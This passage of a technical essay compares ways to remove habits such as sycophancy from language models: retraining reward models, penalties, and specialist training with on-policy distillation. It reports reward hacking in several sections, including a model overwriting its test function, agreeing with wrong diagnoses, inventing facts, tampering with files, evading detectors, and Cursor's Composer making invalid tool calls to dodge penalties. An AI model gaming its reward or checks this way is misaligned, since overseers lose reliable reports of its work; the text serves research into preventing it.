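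OpenAI's tests also failed to detect the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

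OpenAI's immediate remedy was to go back to an older model and leave changes to the reward for later. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI never says it will stop using binary user feedback as a reward. OpenAI does promise to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Those steps would catch the next sycophantic model before release, but they don't make the reward less likely to produce one.

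### Retraining the general reward model

User ratings entered the total reward as a separate term that could be removed, but if raters' fondness for compliments is part of the data used to train a general reward model, there is no such term to remove. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to these data, showing mathematically that a particular bias in raters' choices predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

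The developer can then add preference pairs in which the unflattering answer wins, or correct the labels on existing pairs, and train the reward model again. This repair addresses the cause and benefits every later model trained on the new reward. However, a general reward model combines many qualities into one score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, this preserves simple regularities, such as the link between length and quality, better than subtle ones such as concision, because a single score can represent them more easily. A few thousand new pairs may therefore train the reward model to penalise exclamation marks instead of flattery. Adding data of one kind can also make a reward model less accurate on another, as happened with the judges for maths, code and safety.

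Retraining can also disturb the balance between terms. The weights in the main reward signal suit the old reward model's spread of scores. If the new model's typical gap between a good and a bad answer is twice as wide, this has the same effect as doubling its weight, and every other term loses influence. The developer has to rescale the scores and then check many behaviours unrelated to the complaint.

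### Why a penalty is hard to weight

Adding a penalty looks much easier, though its size, λ, is hard to choose. The developer subtracts λ from the total reward whenever a detector finds the unwanted behaviour, and leaves everything else alone. The detector can be the narrow reward model that would otherwise train a specialist, though it would still make the errors such models make.

Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising above its rate in the reference model. For a single prompt, their result follows from the formula above. A penalty λ on responses with the behaviour multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), and the rate stays where it was if the result equals m₀, so

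λ(x) = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

The right penalty depends on the prompt. It might be large when a user shares a poem and zero when the user asks for a train time. A single λ for all prompts will be too small for some and larger than necessary for others. Even a penalty of exactly the right size only keeps the habit at its old rate, so reducing the habit requires a larger one.

The average m₁ also includes everything else that raises the scores of flattering replies. If flattering replies tend to be warmer or more thorough, the penalty has to outweigh the reward for those qualities too. A small penalty then fails to reduce the flattery, and a large one also makes the model's replies less warm.

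Subtracting the average score of the other responses adds another complication. If k of the G responses to a prompt show the habit, the penalty changes the advantage of each of them by

−λ × (G − k) / (G − 1)

If every sampled answer to a prompt opens with a compliment, every answer loses the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the penalty, however large it is. With 16 answers per prompt, this happens in 19% of groups if the model opens with a compliment 90% of the time, and in 85% of groups if it does this 99% of the time. A penalty can therefore have almost no effect on an entrenched habit at first. The developer would need to add answers without compliments from another source to give the algorithm something to compare.

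Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. If four correct answers would score 1 each, but one flatters and loses 0.1, the flattering answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58. A penalty of 0.001 or 10 would give the same advantages, because the penalty is the only difference in the group. If only two of the four answers are correct, and one of those two flatters, the same penalty of 0.1 gives the flattering correct answer an advantage of 0.89 and the other correct answer 1.10. Training then makes both more probable, so it reinforces the flattery. The same penalty can therefore have a large effect on easy prompts and very little on hard ones.

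### Penalties and filters under test

Penalties work well when detection is exact. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, cheating always involves tampering with a file, so comparing files catches it. For a model that had learned from the contaminated examples, they reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the model kept improving at the real task. An instruction in the prompt not to tamper with the tests suppressed cheating faster, but the stricter of two versions reduced the share of puzzles the model really solved to zero. The effect of the penalties also carried over to ordinary programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, where cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15%. But even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25 and an honest failure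 earned nothing, so the model still gained by cheating on puzzles it could not solve.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties for reward hacking that rely on imperfect detectors. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. In each of their three environments, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to reward hack without being prompted to. In the first, it could overwrite the function that tested its code. In the second, a medical chat, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earned half the reward of a correct answer. In the third, it wrote biographies and could gain points for detail by inventing facts.

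The detectors were a judge (a much larger language model) and a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input). The team either penalised the responses a detector flagged or dropped them, a method it calls screening. It ran every experiment ten times, each with the training data in a different order. For comparison, it trained the same model with the loophole closed, which amounts to removing the faulty term.

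In the coding environment, a simple penalty did badly with either detector. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved far fewer problems than those trained without the loophole. The team also simulated detectors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time. These did at least as well as the real detectors, even when the real ones had started out more accurate, because random errors leave no pattern for the model to exploit.

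Their reward figures show why the weight matters. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the penalty was 3 points. With a simulated detector that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns about 1.25. The two earn the same if honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, which was the model's success rate before training. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 points, so hacking still earns much more. This may help explain why easier training problems reduced the hacking. Without any detector, all runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, but only 60% of those on the easiest set did.

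Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution. Weak penalties, and detectors that flagged too little, did not reduce hacking. Strong penalties suppressed it more often, but they also increased the training pressure towards responses that the detector missed. With the strongest penalty, scaled to the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only incorrect answers.

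They then applied these lessons to the other two environments, using easier problems, more sensitive thresholds, a stronger judge, and screening instead of penalties for the probe. The table shows how the rate of reward hacking changed compared with training without a detector.

| Environment | Detector | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat (agreeing with errors) | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
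| Medical chat (agreeing with errors) | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies (invented facts) | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies (invented facts) | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical chat, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level the model reached when it earned nothing for agreeing with errors, and the judge did so without any loss of accuracy. A well-designed penalty can therefore match removing the faulty term, at least for one small model and a known loophole. This required knowledge of the habit, a capable judge and several changes to the training. Wong and colleagues still say that monitoring is no substitute for designing the environment carefully.

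### Repairing the reward while the model is in use

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, repairs its reward during live training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the model before release. In comparisons between versions of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages after this training.

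Composer twice learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. In one case, the problem involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. A discarded response has no effect on the weights, while training on a failed attempt makes its tokens less probable. The model therefore began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. The behaviour is similar to calling tools that don't exist, and it was caused by a gap in the reward. A narrow reward model might have suppressed the invalid calls, but the gap would have remained, and the next cycle could have brought them back within hours.

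In the second case, Composer's reward depended partly on the quality of its edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward did not limit them, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward function. A penalty on flattery could have a similar effect if the model can avoid it by not commenting on users' work.

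### A new run, and other objections

The most obvious objection to repairing the reward is that the general model must then train on it again. This need not mean starting over. At Cursor, a change to the reward takes effect in the next cycle, but few developers use a stream of user reactions to produce a new model several times a day. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI resorted to a prompt. Retraining may also change more than the unwanted habit. Wong and colleagues' runs differed only in the order of the data, yet only some hacked the reward. After a single corrected run, a developer can't easily tell which changes in behaviour came from the correction and which from chance.

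Interactions between rewards are also hard to predict, as the changes to GPT-4o showed. Advocates of repairing the reward can fairly point out that any correction of the general model needs broad testing, whichever method produced it. But changing the main reward signal requires more testing because it affects every prompt in the run.

Late discovery may be the most serious of these problems. OpenAI took several months to trace the goblins, although the audit that traced them was simple. A developer could routinely run the same comparison on every reward term, before a habit becomes obvious. OpenAI says the investigation left it with new tools for such audits. But someone still has to name the habit first, and OpenAI's list included the creature words only because one researcher had happened to notice them.

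Even a prompt audit mainly helps models that have not been trained yet. If a model already has the habit, the developer needs a way to change its behaviour without repeating the original training.

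## The case for training a specialist and distilling it into the general model

A developer can correct a finished model without changing its main reward signal. The developer makes a copy of the general model, called the specialist, and trains it against a narrow reward model until it rarely flatters. The developer then uses the specialist's token probabilities to adjust the general model. Because the reinforcement learning takes place in the specialist, the developer can test the specialist and discard it if it has gone wrong.

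### The procedure

The specialist should start as a copy of the current general model. Distillation passes on every difference between teacher and student, so a specialist made from an older version would also move the student back towards how it behaved before its latest training.

The developer trains the copy on prompts that tend to bring out the habit, so as to maximise

E[−λ × b(x, y)] − β × KL(π_S ‖ π_ref)

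π_S is the specialist, π_ref is the general model before any correction, and, as before, b is the score for the habit and λ is the size of the penalty. Many training recipes for maths drop the KL term. The usual explanation, which Lambert broadly accepts in *Q&A 3*, a set of lecture slides, is that a program checks the answers, so there is little to over-optimise. A narrow reward model is only a learned approximation, so training against it still needs the KL term.

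Next, the developer tests the specialist on ordinary tasks and checks for flattery with a judge that wasn't used in training. If the specialist has learned to exploit a flaw in the narrow reward model, or its answers have become curt, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again before changing the general model.

In the last stage, the general model is the student. It writes a response, and the specialist computes the probability it would have given to each token, which takes a single pass over the finished text. Training then minimises

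L = E[ Σ ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

where y_t is token number t, y_<t is the text before it, the sum runs over all the tokens, and the average is over responses that the student, π, writes itself. This loss equals KL(π ‖ π_S). Practitioners call it the reverse KL, because classic distillation puts the teacher's distribution first.

In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
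specialist = copy(general)
original   = copy(general)        # never changes
train specialist by reinforcement learning on
    narrow_reward(x, y) - beta * KL(specialist, original)

repeat:
    x = a batch of prompts
    y = responses written by general
    for each token t in y:
        signal[t] = log P_specialist(y[t] | x, y[<t])
                  - log P_general(y[t] | x, y[<t])
    change the weights of general by
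        signal[t] * gradient of log P_general(y[t] | x, y[<t])
```

The update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with the signal in place of the advantage. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article that helped to popularise the method, notes that code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be adapted by changing one line, so that the teacher replaces the reference model. The article also calls the reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the student does what the teacher would probably do. However, if the specialist has learned to fool the narrow reward model, the student will learn to do the same.

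### A signal for every token

Suppose the general model (the student) opens a reply with "Great" 20% of the time, and the specialist would do so 2% of the time. When the student writes "Great", the signal is ln(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and the update makes that token less probable. The specialist gives all other openings a total probability of 0.98, compared with the student's 0.80, so if it has raised them all in proportion, each gets a signal of about +0.2. The weighted average of the two signals is −0.30, which is the negative of the reverse KL at this token. The signals shrink to zero as the student approaches the specialist's 2%, whereas a penalty without a KL term would keep lowering the probability of "Great".

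After "Great", both models give "question" a high probability, so that token gets a signal near zero. Thinking Machines Lab shows a similar pattern in a real example, where a small model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The tokens that begin the wrong approach get the largest penalties, while the wrong final answer gets almost none because it is predictable from the preceding text.

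For an ideal specialist, one can work out exactly where the signal falls. Such a specialist multiplies the probability of each flattering response by exp(−λ/β) and then rescales. Adding up the results over all the ways a response could continue gives its probability for a single token. At the start of distillation, when the student is still identical to the reference model, the signal for a token is therefore

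ln[ (1 − c × q_after) / (1 − c × q_before) ], with c = 1 − exp(−λ/β)

Here q_before is the chance that the general model will flatter somewhere in the response, given the text so far, and q_after is that chance after it writes the token. Suppose λ is 2.5 times β and the model begins a reply with "That is a great question".

| Text written | Chance of flattery before | Chance of flattery after | Signal |
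|---|---|---|---|
| "That" | 20% | 50% | −0.41 |
| "is a" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "great" | 50% | 100% | −1.89 |
| "question", and the rest of the reply | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The signals add up to −2.30, the same total as for a reply that opens with "Great". The specialist in effect divides the penalty for the whole response among the tokens that made flattery more likely, and a token that doesn't affect the chance of flattery gets no penalty. A single score for the whole response would penalise the facts in this reply as much as the compliment.

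Training a real specialist also shifts the probabilities of tokens unrelated to flattery, and distillation copies those shifts. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues compared the distillation signal on reasoning problems with an estimate of the update that would most improve the student's chance of success. The two agreed much better on wrong responses than on correct ones, where the signal tended to be noisy. If the same holds for habits, the specialist's signal is most useful on responses that show the habit, and much of what it adds on responses without it is noise.

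Comparing the student with the teacher on one token per position seems to be enough. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that using only the token the student had written worked about as well as using the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. Using only the most probable token made training unstable.

### Why the student should write the text

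The developer could instead let the specialist write replies and train the general model to imitate them. Few of those replies would contain flattery, so the general model would learn to open with a compliment less often. It would still sometimes write "What a" in use, and the replies would not teach it what to do next. On-policy distillation trains the general model in the situations its own writing leads to, which change as it learns.

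Training a model to imitate text can damage it even if the text is ideal. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers to a broad set of prompts. On average, such data should change nothing, but the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training moves the weights a little, and the data then no longer match what the model would write.

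*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct comparison. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining data by rewriting harmful web pages or turning them into refusals. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. During distillation, the student also trained on normal instruction data to keep its general abilities. The team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on school maths problems.

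| How the student learned safety | Harmful compliance | After maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| On-policy, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |

Both students of the safety-pretrained teacher were about equally safe at first, but only the on-policy student stayed fairly safe after the unrelated fine-tuning. It also kept its general abilities, with an average accuracy of 48.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 27.4% for the instruction-tuned version of the teacher. The safety advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

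The direction of the divergence may explain part of the difference, because the off-policy student trained on the forward KL, with the teacher's distribution first. The last row of the table matters most for a narrow correction. The teacher in that row got its good behaviour from training after pretraining, as a specialist does, and on-policy distillation from it gave no lasting protection. These results give no reason to expect a correction to survive later training merely because the student wrote the text it trained on.

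*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026) separates the factors that Shang and colleagues varied together. In distillation from strong models to weaker ones, it found no consistent advantage for student-written text in final accuracy, forgetting, or the number of weights changed. The direction of the KL largely determined how stable training was, and the learning rate determined how much the student forgot. Student-written text did consistently help with harder variants of the task, and it may have reduced the accidental transfer of the teacher's style. If that effect is real, it would be the best reason to use on-policy distillation for a narrow correction, which should transfer only the intended change.

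### Distillation as reinforcement learning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Adding and subtracting log π_ref inside the loss doesn't change its value, so minimising KL(π ‖ π_S) is the same as maximising

E[ log( π_S(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the standard objective with β equal to 1. The reward is the log-ratio of the specialist to the original model, which is the specialist's policy shift. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the student gets a reward at every token, not just at the end. For an ideal specialist, the log-ratio equals the narrow reward divided by the β used to train the specialist, apart from a constant for each prompt. Distillation therefore gives the general model the narrow reward already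 split up by token.

Ordinary distillation fixes the balance between the reward and the KL term at one to one. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor, here called s, and leave the KL term as it is. The ideal student is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( π_S(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^s

The student is unchanged when s is 0, matches the specialist when s is 1, and moves further in the same direction when s is above 1. If the specialist is ideal, distillation multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(−sλ/β). In the example where 20% of replies contain flattery and λ is 2.5 times β, the rate falls to 6.7% at s = 0.5, 2.0% at s = 1, and 1.1% at s = 1.25. The developer can therefore adjust the strength of the correction without retraining the specialist.

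In the experiments, copies of Qwen3-4B were trained by reinforcement learning on maths or on code, and each copy was then distilled into the original model.

| Average accuracy | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Specialist | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, s = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, s = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Standard distillation recovered nearly everything the specialists had learned, including the length of their answers. With s between 0 and 1, the student's accuracy and answer length fell between those of the original model and the specialist. At s = 1.25, the student outperformed its teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the maths teacher's score only to 46.9%, so extra training alone does not explain the student's lead.

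When the factor s was 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student then exploits tokens whose log-ratio is extreme only by chance, which would mean it is over-optimising the specialist's policy shift. Answers also kept getting longer as s rose above 1. A developer who used a factor above 1 to remove the last traces of flattery would also amplify everything else the specialist had picked up, such as a colder tone. Training the specialist for longer has the same drawback, but the developer can inspect the specialist before distilling it into the general model.

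### The original model as a second teacher

A correction for flattery should not affect how the model writes code. To preserve such behaviour, the developer can mix in unrelated prompts and use the original model as the teacher for them. At first this has no effect, because the student and the original are identical. If the correction starts to change the student's code, the two models' probabilities diverge, and the training signal from the original pushes the student back towards it.

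The original model still has the bad habit, however, and if it also flatters on the supposedly unrelated prompts, the student will learn to keep flattering there. The developer should therefore first score the original's answers with the narrow reward model and keep only prompts on which the original seldom flatters.

Thinking Machines Lab tested an earlier version of a model as a teacher for a later one. The lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of 70% documents and 30% chat. The model learned about the company but became worse at following instructions, and no mix of documents and chat prevented this. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

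| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After fine-tuning | 36% | 79% |
| After distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points the model had lost on instruction following. The student's knowledge of the documents improved, although the teacher had not been trained on them. This is good evidence that distillation on one set of prompts can leave behaviour on other prompts intact, but it comes from one model and one pair of tests. The lab was also restoring a broad skill that the model had recently had, whereas a narrow correction has to introduce something new.

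Distilling from two teachers can also produce conflicting updates. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for role-play, which cut its average on general benchmarks from 53.4 to 30.9. They then distilled from the original model on general prompts and from the role-play model on role-play prompts. The two teachers' updates mostly pointed in opposing directions, so mixing them in one batch cancelled part of each. Ordinary mixing raised the general average to 43.8.

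To address this, they alternated between two teachers, making three updates from the original model and then one from the role-play model, and trained mainly on the samples where teacher and student differed most. This raised the general average to 49.1 and the role-play score from 41.1 to 45.0. Their student started as the damaged specialist, whereas in a narrow correction the student starts as the general model and has much less to recover. The conflict should therefore be milder, but alternating the teachers is an easy precaution.

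### Specialists in large models

Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash is the best documented of the large models made with several specialists. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for areas such as coding, search, maths and safety, then distilled them into one student. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject, and the student itself can serve as a teacher where no specialist is better.

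| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The report claims that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain. Its figures mostly support this, with two exceptions. In web research, the student gained only about a third of the improvement available from the teacher. In creative writing, it scored almost four points below its own earlier version, which was the best available teacher. None of the twelve tests in this comparison measures safety, the area where a specialist comes closest to correcting behaviour.

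*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar design. DeepSeek trained an expert for each of several domains, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with reward models tailored to that domain, and merged the experts into one student by minimising the reverse KL. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that there were more than ten teachers and that the student learned from their probabilities for the full vocabulary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and a student with 250 billion parameters. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation during distillation.

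GLM-5's developers used distillation to restore skills from early stages of reinforcement learning that later stages had eroded. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that they added a final stage in which checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers, each on prompts from its own training. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that, for MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi included a frozen snapshot of the student among the teachers to prevent drift on prompts where the other teachers would lead it toward unfamiliar outputs. This essentially uses the original model as a second teacher.

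These projects show that distillation from specialists works at full scale and can combine many separate changes in one model. But their specialists add or restore skills across whole subjects, and the developers judge them by benchmark scores. None of the projects uses a reward model for a single unwanted behaviour to remove that behaviour from a general model. The evidence for correcting a single behaviour this way therefore comes from tests of the method's separate parts.

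### When the transfer fails

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues studied why, using small models and maths problems, and identified two conditions for distillation to succeed.

First, the teacher and student need similar ways of writing out their reasoning. The team trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. The student learned more from the teacher whose most probable tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. With the other teacher, the overlap reached a similar level later in training, but the student's results were still worse.

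Second, the teacher must have learned something that the student's training did not include. A 1.5-billion-parameter student gained nothing from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, which had higher scores but had learned from the same data. When the student learned from a model of its own size that had received additional reinforcement learning, it closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

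In the successful run, the student and teacher shared a steadily growing fraction of their top tokens, and these shared tokens carried 97–99% of the probability. Training on the shared tokens alone worked almost as well as training on all the student's top tokens. Distillation mostly changes the relative probabilities of continuations that are already likely under both models.

A specialist copied from the general model meets both conditions almost automatically. It writes in nearly the same way, and it has been through reinforcement learning that the general model has not. The changes required are also of the right kind, because a general model that flatters in 20% of its replies already writes the other 80% without flattery.

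Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the teacher is out of date. They took a model that had improved at maths through reinforcement learning and distilled it from its own earlier checkpoint. The student fell back almost exactly to its old level. A larger teacher that scored slightly higher than the student had the same effect. At Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, new knowledge survived distillation from an older model, probably because the lab used prompts unrelated to that knowledge, while Li and colleagues distilled on maths. If a specialist is several versions behind the general model, the developer should therefore expect to lose recent improvements on whatever prompts the distillation uses.

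Long responses can also make training unstable. Li and colleagues got the best results with a maximum response length of about 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late on, starting at the ends of responses and spreading towards the beginning. As a response gets longer, the student's text becomes less like what the teacher would write. Accuracy rose by 37 points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but by only 2 points when it took over after 16,000.

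Flattery usually comes early in a reply, so a developer could distil on short responses. But calls to nonexistent tools may come after an agent has worked for hours, where the specialist's signal is least reliable. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that training collapsed on search tasks when agents were distilled from their own earlier training stages, and attributes the collapse to the reverse KL.

Li and colleagues also found two ways to make distillation work when the student and teacher are poorly matched. One is to fine-tune the student briefly on text the teacher wrote before switching to on-policy distillation. The other is to use prompts from the teacher's own training, which for a specialist means the prompts that brought out the habit. Using only those prompts made the student's output noticeably less varied, so the team recommends mixing in others.

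### Why not apply the narrow reward directly?

A narrow reward model that can train a copy of the general model can also train the general model itself. If distillation worked perfectly, the result would be the same, because the student would have the specialist's policy, which is what direct training aims for. The developer could even release the specialist, since it started as a copy of the general model and no longer flatters.

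Releasing the specialist itself can be the right choice. If a developer has one finished model, one habit to correct and a specialist that passes every test, distilling it back adds a step and gains little. Distillation makes more sense if the specialist has also changed in ways the developer doesn't want. The developer can then choose which prompts the specialist teaches, use the original model to preserve behaviour on the others, and set the strength of the correction. Distillation also helps if there are several specialists, since the developer can release only one model.

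Training a separate specialist also helps when the general model is still training on its main reward. Adding the narrow reward to the main one brings back the difficulty of weighting a penalty. If the model trains on the two rewards in turn, each stage can undo part of what the other achieved. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes an Nvidia model trained in successive stages of reinforcement learning, reports that optimising for human preferences partly reduced how well the model followed instructions. Its developers added on-policy distillation to restore the balance between the two.

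Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the objection in *SMOPD*. They trained small models to call software tools, using an accuracy reward for choosing the right call and a format reward for putting the output in the required format. The accuracy reward took many values, so it could almost always rank a model's eight attempts at a prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, nearly always got 0, which left the algorithm nothing to compare. In a direct run with both rewards weighted equally, only 8.8% of outputs had the right format, even though the algorithm put the two rewards on a common scale.

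Wang and colleagues then trained two specialists from the same model, one with 90% of the weight on accuracy and one with 90% on format, and distilled both into a single student. At every token the student learned from the average of the two teachers' probabilities, while also continuing to train on the balanced rewards. The student's outputs had the right format 97.5% of the time, and its accuracy was about the same as in the direct run.

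This is weaker evidence for specialists than it appears, because the format specialist on its own also reached 97.5%, with slightly higher accuracy than the student. Direct training with different weights had therefore already solved the problem. The student did better only on a separate tool-use benchmark, scoring 87.1% against the specialist's 80.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, direct training reached 97.5% at equal weights, and distillation added nothing to the format score. The format test had only 80 prompts, but that is enough to distinguish 8.8% from 97.5%.

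An entrenched habit resembles the format problem, and at first a penalty on it has as little effect on a specialist as on the general model. But the developer can use stronger measures on the specialist, such as a very large weight on the narrow reward or clean answers from another source, without disturbing the general model. The distillation that follows doesn't depend on differences between answers. If the student opens with "Great" 99% of the time and the specialist would do so 2% of the time, each "Great" gets a signal of −3.9, even if every answer in the batch begins with it. This allowed GLM-5's developers to sample one response per prompt.

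A developer can also transfer what a specialist has learned with less compute. Merging the models by averaging their weights requires no further training. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), merging specialists for text and images closed 67% of the gap between the base model and its teachers before any distillation, though the paper also mentions a merge of text specialists that closed less than half. It cites another study in which merging recovered most of the gains and well-tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy method. A developer with a working specialist should probably try a merge first and check whether the habit is gone, since the test takes almost no compute.

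## Using a small model to correct a larger one, and what it saves

A specialist that starts as a full copy of the general model takes as much compute to train as the general model. A developer with a 70-billion-parameter general model may prefer to train a 7-billion-parameter specialist, because generating responses and training on them takes far less compute with a small model. But ordinary distillation trains the student to imitate everything the teacher does, including its mistakes, so a large model that learns from a small one to stop flattering might also get worse at arithmetic.

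*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with two maths models. The student, R1-Distill-7B, solved 56.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths but solved only 51.3%. After distillation, the student's score fell to about 50%.

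A small teacher can improve a larger student. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths. At its peak, every student scored higher than its smaller teacher. A 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 39.8% raised a 14-billion-parameter student from roughly 72% to 77.7%. The gains came early in training, and with the smallest teacher, scores then clearly fell while the reward derived from the teacher kept rising, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so a long enough run pulls even a much better student towards the teacher's level.

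### Transferring the change instead of the model

The remedy is to transfer only the small model's policy shift. Let μ₀ be the small model before reinforcement learning against the narrow reward model, and μ₁ the same model afterwards. If that training reaches its ideal end point, the log-ratio of the two divides the narrow reward among the tokens, just as it does for a full-size specialist:

Σ log( μ₁(y_t | x, y_<t) / μ₀(y_t | x, y_<t) ) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

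Anything the small model did equally before and after training, mistakes included, cancels out.

The large general model then writes its own responses and trains on these token rewards, with a KL penalty of strength α for moving away from π_ref, the large model before the correction. The ideal solution has the same form as for a full-size specialist with an adjustable strength, here 1/α, except that the ratio now comes from two small models:

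π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( μ₁(y | x) / μ₀(y | x) )^(1/α)

Suppose the right answer to a user's question is yes, and the reply must begin with one of three words. The small model can't answer the question reliably, but the large one usually answers it correctly.

| Chance of each first word | "Great" | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Small model after training | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
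| Large model before correction | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Large model after copying the small one | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Large model after the policy shift | 2.2% | 88% | 9.8% |

Training multiplied the small model's probability for "Great" by 0.1 and its other probabilities by 1.1. The same factors turn the large model's 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08 into 0.02, 0.792 and 0.088. These add up to 0.90, and dividing each by 0.90 gives the last row. The odds of "Great" fall by a factor of 11 in both models, but "Yes" is still nine times as likely as "No" in the large model, which would lose that knowledge if it copied the small model.

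With an ideal penalty on flattery, the rewards in a flattering response add up to λ/β less than those in a clean one, however often the small model flatters. But the small model's tendencies affect how the reward is divided among the tokens, because a token loses reward if it makes the small model more likely to flatter later. Suppose the small model nearly always follows "That is a" with a compliment, while the large model often follows it with a criticism. The opening words lose reward, and the first word of the criticism gains it back. Feng and colleagues credit each token only with its own reward, so the opening words get no credit for the later gain, and training makes them less probable even though no flattery followed.

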